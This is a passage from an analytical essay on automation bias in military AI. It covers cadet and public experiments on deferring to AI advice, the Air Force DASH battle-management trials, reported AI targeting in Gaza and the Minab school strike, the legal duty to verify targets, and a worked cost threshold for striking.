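Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets were just as reluctant as the public to follow good advice. Cadets "rejected" it in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. This comparison looks doubtful because, although they describe these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, the number of rounds (516 for cadets and 1,592 for the public) is about what one would expect for all the easier rounds with AI advice. If the AI was right in half of these, both groups rejected good advice about 90% of the time. A rate that high is plausible only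 if the count includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it. The figures may therefore be very weak evidence of distrust of AI.

The same problem affects the paper's headline figures for automation bias, 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public. They seem to be shares of all rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, which would explain why they are about half the adjusted rates.

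The researchers suggest that West Point's training in military decisions and AI may have made the cadets more careful, but they don't claim to have proved it. Other differences between the groups could also have contributed. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, which could have helped them reject wrong advice without any special training in AI, and five practice rounds measure skill too crudely to control for that difference completely.

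### What surveys of trust can predict

On a general index of trust in AI that runs from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, yet the public followed wrong advice about twice as often. A survey that reported only this index would have missed that difference. Attitudes to AI also did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice.

Differences between the groups were clearer on more specific questions. Among the public, those who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points. Among cadets, those who disagreed were ahead by 6.9 points. Cadets were both more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers.

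Kahn and colleagues cite similar findings from surveys by Paul Lushenko, one of them with Robert Sparrow. Some of the military groups surveyed trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding" of how to use and oversee it. Such answers are useful for planning training, but they are weak evidence of what an officer will do with a particular recommendation and ten seconds to consider it.

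### Confident wording

The descriptions of the adviser's testing amount to a small experiment on confident wording. In the nine-country survey, describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate at which people changed their answers by about 1.7 percentage points. Cadets reacted more strongly. They changed 8.5% of their answers after advice from a well-tested adviser, human or AI, and 4.6% after advice from one still in testing. (The paper's tables give overall rates about twice as high as its text, for cadets and the public alike.)

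It makes sense to trust a tested adviser more, and Kahn and colleagues credit the cadets for doing so. But both kinds of adviser in the experiment were equally likely to be wrong, so the extra trust did not improve accuracy. A commander is in a similar position when told that a targeting model is "extensively tested" but not given its error rate.

Participants in the nine-country survey followed a human adviser more often than an AI when both were well tested, but followed the AI more often when both were still in testing. They may have assumed that even unfinished software makes fewer mistakes than a half-trained analyst, which is not a safe assumption about a vision model in unfamiliar terrain.

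The wording had little effect on people whose general trust in AI was below the median. A warning that a model is unreliable could therefore have more effect on people who tend to believe the model, and so need the warning, than on people who would have ignored the model anyway.

### Showing how uncertain the machine is

Past test results describe a system's outputs in general, but a user needs to know which particular outputs to doubt. Tomsett and colleagues, including a researcher from the US Army Research Laboratory, argue that a machine should show how uncertain it is about each output. People normally learn where a system makes mistakes by using it for a long time, but in a coalition operation they may have to use an ally's software they have never seen before.

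One technique they recommend is evidential learning, in which the model assigns each label an amount of evidence as well as a percentage. Suppose it assigns one truck 8 units of evidence for "launcher" and 2 for "tanker". The estimated chance of a launcher is 80%, but because there is so little evidence, the 90% interval runs from about 57% to 96%. For a second truck with 80 units and 20, the estimate is still 80%, but the interval narrows to about 73% to 86%. A screen that showed only "80%" would not show this difference. The intervals are reliable only if the model can detect unfamiliar images, which is technically difficult.

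Under a deadline, a model's uncertainty estimates would probably help most by showing an analyst what to check. Suppose a model labels 100 vehicles and gets 20 wrong, and the analyst has time to check 20 labels. Checking 20 at random will find about four mistakes. If the model marks its 20 least certain labels and 12 of those are wrong, checking those will find 12.

Tomsett and colleagues offer an argument, not an experiment, so they do not show that people would use the intervals well. The cadets' response to the descriptions of testing is mildly encouraging because it suggests that military users adjust to information about reliability, but it also suggests that they would adjust just as readily if the information were wrong.

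### Explanations

An explanation could reveal that a model has relied on something irrelevant, such as camouflage. It could also show that what the model learned does not match what the commander needs. Tomsett and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises types of vehicle when the analyst needs to know how much of a threat the vehicles pose. Two vehicles with similar shapes may have very different weapons.

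Many explanations of neural networks come from a separate technique applied after the model has produced its answer. These explanations have proved hard to validate, and some have failed basic checks of whether they reflect the model's workings at all. Such an explanation could easily make a wrong label more convincing.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question an output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple, or that took a lot of mental effort to follow, could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. A deadline probably makes this worse. An officer with only a minute may take three paragraphs of reasoning as a sign of quality without reading them. A short pointer to something the officer can check, such as "identified from the shape of the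 rear axle", seems more useful.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

In both aircraft experiments, every participant gave an answer before seeing the advice. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the results can't show whether deciding first helps. Participants still changed some right answers to wrong ones, so deciding first is not complete protection.

Recording an analyst's answer before showing the model's still helps staff find likely errors. Suppose an analyst and a vision model choose between two labels for each vehicle, and each is right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes. They will agree on 68% of vehicles, and when they agree they will be right about 94% of the time (0.64/0.68). When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the staff can spend most of their time on that 32% of vehicles. But if the analyst sees the model's label first and always accepts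 it, the two will agree every time and be right only 80% of the time.

The gain would be smaller if the same decoy fooled both of them. People may also reject good advice because they have committed to a first answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate this commitment from distrust of AI.

Deciding before seeing the machine's advice may take less time than it seems. A targeting cell that has 72 seconds for each target could look at the image for ten seconds before the label appears. This would be much harder with a written assessment of 40 intercepts, because the software is supposed to save people from having to read them.

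### What a deadline does

Horowitz and Kahn accept earlier research as establishing that time pressure increases reliance on automation. In their own experiment, people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often after AI advice in the harder rounds. In those rounds, people had less time and a worse view of the aircraft, and the harder rounds always came after the easier ones. The increase could therefore be due to the shorter deadline, the hidden features or fatigue.

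People would also be rational to rely more on advice when an image is unclear. Their reliance is more worrying when they could have checked the answer but did not because they were in a hurry. To isolate the effect of time pressure, researchers would have to show the same images with different time limits and see whether people accepted more wrong advice when they had less time.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

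The US Air Force tested more realistic work in 2025, in three Las Vegas experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams had about two weeks to build tools for air battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, and then tried them in simulated combat.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) is an official account of DASH 1. American and Canadian battle managers had to work out which actions, such as an attack, a rescue or a resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable. They first went through a scenario without the software, then through similar ones with it. Average decision time fell to a seventh, and the software produced three times as many valid options, with errors "on par" with human ones. Because crews always used the software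 second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

In DASH 2, in July, the task was to choose the best available weapon for a target. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, the official release, again describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance. DASH 3, in September, required a full course of action, such as a route of attack with supporting aircraft or a plan to move aircraft from a damaged base. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an article on a military media site, gives the Air Force's figures for DASH 3.

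| Experiment | People without the tools | Software | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | No time published | Team's decision time cut to a seventh | Errors on par with people's |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | On par with people overall, about 70% valid for one tool |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |

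The times for DASH 2 come from Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team that ran the experiments. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used them to calculate that the software was 400 times faster per plan and 120 times faster for a whole set of plans. The team's director, Colonel John Ohlund, put the speedup at only sixteen times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. In the same article, a participating airman estimated that the task took about ten minutes without the tools. These figures may measure different things, so "400 times faster" is a poor summary of what a crew would experience.

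None of them clearly includes the time needed to check the plans. If an operator spends one minute checking each of the ten machine plans, the total is a little over ten minutes, compared with 16 for the human plans. Checking only the top three brings the total to about three minutes. The software would still save time, but how much depends mainly on the checking the plans need.

Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That averages about 300 solutions and three minutes per problem, too little time for anyone to read them all. The tools ranked their solutions, so the most useful figure would be how often the top few were valid, but the official accounts do not give it.

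### Plans that would not have worked

Claude told reporters that the machine plans in DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense reported that he called the errors subtle. *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, in The War Zone, gives his example of a plan that matched a target with an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. He blamed the errors on the two-week schedule and said that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans. A battle manager at the same event told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

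This doesn't necessarily contradict the official claim that the software was as accurate as people, because people's plans also had faults. If 70% of the plans from each were valid, a crew with three plans would have about one bad plan, and a machine with ten would have three. The official release says one change to an algorithm would have raised that tool's validity from 70% to more than 90%, but this figure is a projection rather than the result of a second test.

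The DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. The 97% rating is therefore weak evidence that the tools no longer had the weather problem that Claude described two months after DASH 2. Ohlund also said that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3, but a plan to fire a real infrared missile through cloud might not have counted as one, because it contains no invented facts.

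### How far to trust 97% and 48%

The DASH 3 ratings are the most striking result of the series and the hardest to interpret. The Air Force evaluated the plans, but in its published account it does not identify the raters, define "viable and tactically valid", or say whether the raters knew which plans came from software. In DASH 2, the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on the operators' performance and workload, so a fuller analysis may exist.

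The comparison is also between the best tool and typical human performance, and picking the best of several results increases the role of chance. If seven tools each produced 30 plans, and each tool had a true accuracy of 90%, there would be about a 76% chance that at least one would score 97% or better by luck. The Air Force has not published the number of plans behind its percentages or the other tools' scores, so outsiders can't tell how much luck contributed.

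Ohlund gave several other reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Most participants had trained for air operations, but the organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems involving ships, satellites and electronic warfare. One participant had only two years' training. The participants worked under heavy pressure, without their usual classified networks, after reading about 20 pages of new material. The company that made the best tool had cleaned up the data and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational planning.

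These caveats explain both why people did badly and why the software did well. A crew with years of experience in a familiar task would probably score above 48%. But real wars also produce unfamiliar problems and exhausted staffs, and software that stores every missile's range would be valuable then. The result is good evidence that a tool can outperform overloaded people when somebody has prepared its data, but much weaker evidence about a tool handling conflicting reports from an enemy trying to deceive it.

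### Did the operators catch the mistakes?

The published DASH results mostly describe how fast the software was and how good its plans were. They do not include how often operators accepted a bad plan or rejected a good one, which the aircraft experiments tried to measure.

Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who began DASH 3 as a sceptic, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. An operator has to find the missing 20% to use such a plan safely. DefenseScoop reported that tools in DASH 2 often gave reasons for their rankings and that this made battle managers more confident in their decisions, but it gave no figures on whether the decisions became more accurate.

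Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, told the Dayton Daily News (*Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*) that the tools were not perfect but that operators would "love to have them tomorrow". She expects human-machine teams to outperform people or machines working alone. That is plausible if people and software make different mistakes and the people can tell when to intervene. An operator who could not spot the cloud problem could do little more than approve the machine's plan.

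### From volunteers to a command post

The aircraft experiments probably apply best to a junior operator who gets one label for one image and can check it by eye. They are less relevant to a commander who receives a paragraph from a chatbot about an enemy's intentions, because there may be no visible feature, such as a wing shape, to check it against. They also tested only one kind of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. They did not test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no warning, as might happen when a detector misses launchers.

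The exact rates would almost certainly differ in battle, because cadets risked nothing if they misidentified an aircraft on a screen. Horowitz and Kahn note earlier research in which people became more wary of algorithms as the stakes rose, so fear of hitting their own side might make officers more careful. But fatigue and haste would make them more likely to accept the machine's answer. It is not clear which effect would be stronger in a long battle.

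The advice in the experiments was also wrong half the time, far more often than any system a military would be likely to keep using. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Suppose a system is wrong 20% of the time and its users catch half of the mistakes, so that 10% of the final answers are wrong. Engineers then cut the system's error rate to 5%, and the users, who now rarely see a mistake, catch only one in ten. The final error rate falls to 4.5%, but a commander who assumes that users still catch half of the mistakes would expect 2.5%.

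An experiment of ten rounds in one sitting can't measure the effects of a year of use. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that officers develop judgement by making decisions themselves, and that habitually deferring to software will gradually weaken it. They want military academies to require cadets to write out their reasoning and practise challenging one another's conclusions. The argument is reasonable, but testing it would require a long study of the same officers.

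Orders can matter more than individual psychology. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, bad results may follow even if no operator is biased. An hourly quota of targets is, in effect, such a requirement for the cell that has to meet it.

People respond to what they hear about a system's reliability, whether or not it is true, and this pattern seems the most likely to carry over. The difference between cadets and the public also suggests that deference is not fixed, although it remains unclear how much training can change it.

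The Air Force is in a good position to find out. In May 2026 it held MASH, a larger follow-up. Ohlund said that the analysis was continuing and that early trends again showed faster decisions (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). At a future event, the Air Force could plant flawed plans among a tool's good ones, such as a plan to use an infrared weapon on a cloudy day. Half of the crews, chosen at random, would see the machine's plans immediately, and the others only after sketching their own. If each half faced 200 planted flaws and one caught 60% of them while the other caught 45%, the difference would be hard to attribute to chance. Repeating the test with shorter deadlines would show how much crews still check when they have to hurry.

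## Target recommendations in Gaza and Iran

Volunteers in the aircraft experiments had up to ten seconds to respond and nothing at stake. An Israeli intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each person in Gaza whom a machine had marked for possible killing. American commanders reportedly set aside warnings about old data before a missile hit a school in Iran. Most of the evidence on both cases comes from anonymous sources, and neither the Israeli nor the American government has accepted the main claims.

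### Scores for the people of Gaza

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI that generated targets. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for those characteristics in everyone else. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, gives examples of what could raise such a score, including changing phones every few months or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

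People who scored above a cut-off became potential targets, and the list reached 37,000 names at its longest. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the names by hand and judged 90% of them correct. The army then approved wide use of the list, accepting that about one person in ten was on it by mistake. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had chosen someone. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent the 20 seconds mainly on checking that the target was male.

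Checking 37,000 names would take one officer about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each. The check could reveal that a woman had been listed by mistake, because the groups' fighters are men, but it could not distinguish a fighter from another man, such as his brother.

In a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli military denied the central claim, saying it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces may attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The two accounts differ most on whether analysts did examine each target independently. The system's logs might show how long they spent on each one, which a written requirement doesn't show.

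In September 2024, Human Rights Watch reported that Lavender seems to have learned from data on a set of known militants and a much larger population whose status nobody had established. Without a group of confirmed civilians to test on, developers would find it hard to measure how often such a system marks civilians by mistake. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Lavender gave people a percentage score, and described arguments inside the military about the quality of AI-produced intelligence. Neither report came from an official inquiry, and in 2026 Just Security still referred to Israel's "reported use" of the system.

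### What a 90% sample check means

Suppose staff checked 400 names chosen at random from the list and judged 360 of them to be militants. The 95% confidence interval for the share of militants on the whole list is about 87% to 93%, so roughly 2,600 to 4,800 of the 37,000 names would be wrong. This estimate already reflects the base rate in Gaza, because the sample comes from the list.

The 90% figure is an average over people with very different evidence against them, so it doesn't give the chance that one named person is a combatant. Half of the list might have scores near 100 and be 99% correct, while the other half has scores just above the cut-off and is 81% correct. For a name from the second half, an officer would face nearly a one-in-five chance that the person is not a combatant.

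The officer may also know something that changes the odds that a target is a militant. Abraham's sources said Lavender had marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant once owned. If an officer learns that a phone changed hands last month, the officer can't use the 90% figure to judge whether its new owner is a militant.

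The figure also goes out of date when the army moves the cut-off. Suppose the check covered a list of 20,000 names that was 90% correct, and the army then lowered the cut-off and added 17,000 names, 60% of them correct. The longer list would be about 76% correct, but staff could still truthfully say that their check found 90%.

The value of the check depends on how the checkers decided that a name was correct. If they relied on the same phone records as the software, they probably repeated some of its mistakes. They were checking for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing, so a name they marked correct could still belong to a civilian under the laws of war, such as an accountant in a ministry.

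A strike also depends on knowing where the person is. The Conversation describes a reported companion system called Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when people on Lavender's list returned home, often to their families. Mistakes about location would add to mistakes about identity, and a strike on a home would endanger anyone else living there even if both were correct.

### The school at Minab

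On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. A UN fact-finding mission put the death toll at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible, which Washington denies, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

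The Pentagon has published no findings. In October it said the investigation was continuing, although officials said the report had been nearly complete for months. Sources said senior officials intended to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest (Bloomberg, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times). In July, three sources told CNN that leaders had not ordered the intelligence review that normally follows such a strike (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, 2026).

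The history of the site is the best-established part of the case, because outsiders can check it against satellite images. The school building once belonged to the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard naval base. Amnesty International found that a wall appeared between them between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and Google Earth shows an outdoor play area from as early as 2017. The school also had its own website. According to Yeniçağ's *ABD'nin İran'daki okul katliamında istihbarat raporları görmezden gelinmiş*, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told Congress that the school was on an active missile base. Even if he was right about the surrounding land, a working school is not a military target just because it is next to a base.

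The contents of the target record are known only from anonymous sources, but their accounts are fairly consistent. Two people briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN in March that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information (KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). In July, CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the war's opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and had not reached every fixed site, according to Aydogan (2026) in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*.

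An analyst noticed the changes at Minab in 2019 but recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff then reviewed the building several times without correcting the record. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes these details from the Los Angeles Times, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* takes a similar account from Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times article seems to be Bloomberg's story, so the two are probably the same account.

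The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there, so old imagery can't be the whole explanation. Someone also had to check the imagery to see whether the building was still part of the base.

### Did AI play a part?

Central Command used Maven in the campaign, and Military Times reports that the system used Anthropic's Claude, a language model, to rank targets. This does not establish what Maven did with the record for this building. Maven may have only displayed the record on a map, or it may have recommended a strike. Staff may also have skipped a check because they assumed Maven had done it.

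Bloomberg's sources give AI the largest role. The Straits Times reports that Pentagon investigators found over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack, and EconoTimes relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. According to Outlook India, staff apparently expected Maven to spot stale or inconsistent intelligence. If so, they may have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance, which is also automation bias.

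Other sources disagree about where the fault lies. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials say that people supplied the stale data. The article also notes that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already in its files. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express concludes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school.

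These accounts could all be partly true. A person may have classified the building correctly decades ago, and Maven may have passed on that classification after it was no longer correct. But AI's contribution to the strike remains unproven, and the claim that AI chose the school goes well beyond the evidence.

### Why a target record needs two dates

Errors in records of fixed sites build up when checks are put off, even though the sites change slowly. Suppose 1% of the buildings in a target database change use each year. If the database starts with 1,000 correct records and no one checks them, about 10 will be wrong after one year and about 96 after ten.

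One date on each record would not be enough. If staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its classification, a field for the latest review could have shown a recent date beside an obsolete description. A reader needs the date of the newest evidence and the date when someone last used evidence to confirm what the building is for. An invented record might read:

> Building 12 at site 417 is listed as a naval barracks. The newest image of it is from 4 June 2019. Its use was last verified on 11 March 2013, from an image taken that week.

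The six-year gap shows that nobody has used the newer image to confirm the building's purpose. An officer who saw only "naval barracks" would probably assume the description was current. However good its model, software would rank an undated record just as highly whether it was a month or a decade old. With both dates, the software could hold back any fixed target that nobody had verified within the past year.

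The Pentagon's system seems to have had warnings about old data. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that targeting platforms can flag the age of data and prompt further checks. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's system had alerts to re-verify old records, and that a senior officer had to approve adding a site with such records to the strike list. They said commanders went ahead for "expediency".

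The marks therefore need a rule for what happens once one appears, and they should help staff choose what to check first. If most of the opening targets had data from a decade ago, an alert based on age alone would have appeared on most of them. Limiting the alert to sites that had both old data and new walls or entrances would have given commanders a much shorter list.

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. Such a check might well have flagged a school that had its own website, but a building's absence from a public map would not show that it was military. The main American target database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (The Yeshiva World, 2026) reports that Central Command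 has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

### The legal duty to verify

The main treaty rule is Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and not a civilian or civilian object. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

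Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 has a similar presumption for buildings normally used by civilians and names schools as an example. The presumption would help less when a database lists a school as barracks, because an officer who believes the record may have no doubt. The duty to verify matters more in that case because it applies before any doubt arises.

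Many states, including Britain, take "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. Soldiers under fire from a rooftop may have only seconds to identify the shooter, while planners listing a fixed building as a target for the first day of a war may have months to assess it. If a quick look at each of 1,000 targets took five minutes, 20 analysts could finish in a little over four hours. A proper assessment would take longer, but a quick look could show which sites needed one.

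Commanders could answer that a delay would have lost them the element of surprise or given Iran time to launch missiles. That is a good reason to act quickly against a mobile launcher, but it is much less convincing for a building that had been in the files for over a decade, particularly if the attacker chose when the war would begin. The New York Times (2026) reported that information sometimes goes unverified in a war's opening days, but that doesn't show that verification was impossible. Human Rights Watch (2026) says US forces had improved their procedures in recent years, including by using several intelligence sources and confirming that a target was lawful before approving a strike.

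The Protocol has 174 parties, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and, since 2014, Palestine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. Article 57 therefore does not bind the United States or Israel as treaty law. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty, also requires feasible precautions, and both countries accept this. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the specific duty to verify targets part of customary law.

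The presumption of civilian status has been more contested. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to deny that it was customary law. The July 2023 revision says commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

### Does the law imply a percentage?

None of these rules gives a figure for how sure an attacker must be. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, asked whether it was reasonable for someone with the attacker's information to believe that the target was a combatant. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against a fixed threshold, because the certainty a reasonable attacker needs depends on the circumstances, including the military value of the target. When Britain ratified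 the Protocol, it said the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after an assessment.

The argument for a numerical threshold is that some doubt always remains, so if the presumption applied to every doubt, no attack would ever be lawful. It must therefore apply only above some level of doubt, which could in principle be stated as a probability. It is also hard to call a belief that someone is a lawful target reasonable when the person is more likely to be a civilian. This suggests requiring at least a 50% probability that the person is a lawful target, and anyone who gives much weight to the risk of killing a civilian would require considerably more.

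Software makes the question harder to avoid, because somebody has to choose a cut-off score, which the software then applies to everyone. An army that is 90% sure about each of 37,000 people should expect 3,700 mistakes. Those who prefer a case-by-case standard can reply that the law judges each attack on what the attacker knew at the time, but that knowledge includes the error rate if the army has checked a sample.

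A percentage would not show whether an attacker had complied with Article 57, which concerns the effort made to verify a target. Even if a building has a 95% chance of being military, an attacker with five minutes to spare should check a recent image if that could remove most of the doubt. A legal threshold of 90% could make matters worse if staff stopped checking once they reached it. A minimum level of certainty would be more useful when the attacker has to decide and no further checks are possible.

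### Approval without control

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI that raised the problem of officers approving targets they cannot judge. The commission is a bipartisan House body that can hold hearings but cannot send bills to the floor. According to Oliverio, witnesses warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can authenticate them, and that a person with an "approval button" may not have real control. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but no serving commander. The testimony is therefore better evidence of what worries outside experts than of how often officers approve targets they cannot judge.

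The two cases show different ways approval can fail. By Abraham's account, officers in Gaza could reject a name but had little information to base a rejection on. If CNN's sources are right, commanders at Minab had a warning and the authority to wait, but approved the strikes anyway. More information on the screen might have helped in Gaza, but at Minab it would have helped only if the rules had also made the warning harder to override.

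Staff whose job is to look for civilians can provide another check. The Pentagon set up its current programme for preventing and responding to civilian harm under a 2022 plan, and its inspector general reviewed the programme in May 2026, four months before the hearing. That review was about the programme, so it does not replace the unpublished report on Minab. CNN reported that staff cuts ordered by Hegseth had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one. One person could hardly have examined 1,000 targets before the first day of the war, though nobody has shown that a full team would have found the school.

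Several lawmakers want a law requiring the military to verify targets when it uses AI for lethal force. The Trump administration was able to update Directive 3000.09 this year without Congress, according to the Small Wars Journal (2026). In July, three House members from both parties introduced the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). For five years after enactment, it would require a commander or operator who used an AI-enabled system for lethal force to verify the system's targets with a secondary source, which Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes as a non-AI source.

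This would probably have helped with a list like Lavender's, because officers would have needed another reason to believe that a person was a militant. It might not have saved the school, because the obsolete entry in the target database was itself a non-AI source, and a commander who compared Maven's output with it would have found that the two agreed. To catch that error, the second source would have to be recent and independent of the record the software used.

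## Checking a machine's assessment in the time available

A law can require a second source, but a commander still has to decide how much certainty an action needs and whether the action can wait for another check. Both decisions depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

### How sure a commander needs to be

There are two ways to be wrong about the truck under the trees. The commander can strike it and learn that it was a milk tanker, or leave it alone and learn that it was a missile launcher. Let *A* be the cost of wrongly acting, *H* the cost of wrongly holding back, and *p* the probability that the truck is a launcher. Striking then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *A*, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Striking is the cheaper choice when

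*p* > *A* / (*A* + *H*)

If wrongly striking is ten times as harmful as wrongly holding back, the commander should strike only when the probability that the target is valid is above 10/11, or about 91%. At 80%, striking has an expected harm of 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 and holding back 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the commander should hold back. A check that settled the matter would prevent both mistakes, so it is worth making if the delay would cause less than 0.8 in expected harm.

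The loss from a delay depends on what the commander would otherwise do. If the truck is 80% likely to be a launcher, the commander would leave it alone anyway, so a launcher that drives off during the check is no extra loss. The delay uses only the drone's time and the staff's attention. At 95%, the commander would strike at once, with an expected loss of 0.5. If a real launcher has a chance *q* of escaping during the check, the expected loss from waiting is 0.95 × *q*. This is less than 0.5 if *q* is below about 53%. At 99%, the limit on *q* drops to about 10%.

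Few checks are conclusive. Suppose another drone pass would confirm 80% of real launchers but also wrongly confirm 20% of other vehicles. If the initial probability that the target is a launcher is 80%, a confirmation would raise it to 94%, enough to strike. Allowing for the remaining mistakes, the pass would reduce the expected loss from 0.8 to 0.56, so it is worth 0.24. If the pass wrongly confirmed 35% of other vehicles, a confirmation would raise the probability to only 90%, not enough to change the decision.

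The same assessment can justify one action and not another. Moving nearby troops under cover wastes little if the truck is a tanker. If that waste is a tenth as bad as leaving them exposed to a launcher, moving them is justified when the probability of a launcher is above 9%, so an alarm is sufficient even from the detector whose alarms were right 31% of the time.

The commander has to decide deliberately how bad each kind of error would be, within limits that governments and senior headquarters set. A detector can't work this out from an image, but developers can end up deciding it by accident when they choose a default cut-off. If software shows only targets above 80% probability and a unit strikes everything it shows, the unit is behaving as if a wrongful strike were four times as bad as a missed launcher (0.8/0.2).

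The formula is less helpful when nobody can say how bad the worst mistake would be. A building mistaken for a barracks might be an empty warehouse or a school, and wrongly boarding a Chinese ship might cause a brief diplomatic dispute or a war. If acting wrongly is 1,000 times as harmful as wrongly holding back, the threshold is 99.9%, and no headquarters has enough past cases to show that a machine's "99.9%" is calibrated.

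The probability may also be wrong. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) points out that leaders who use AI to reduce uncertainty also introduce uncertainty about whether the AI will fail. For example, a system might be right 95% of the time when it works properly and 30% of the time when an enemy has tampered with it. If there is a 10% chance of tampering, the overall probability that the system is right is 88.5%, and the strike no longer passes the 91% threshold.

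Some legal limits also override the calculation. A commander can't use a target's value to justify lowering the threshold to 20%, at which a strike would probably kill civilians by mistake. Even when the threshold is met, the commander must still verify the target if that is feasible.

### When three reports are really one

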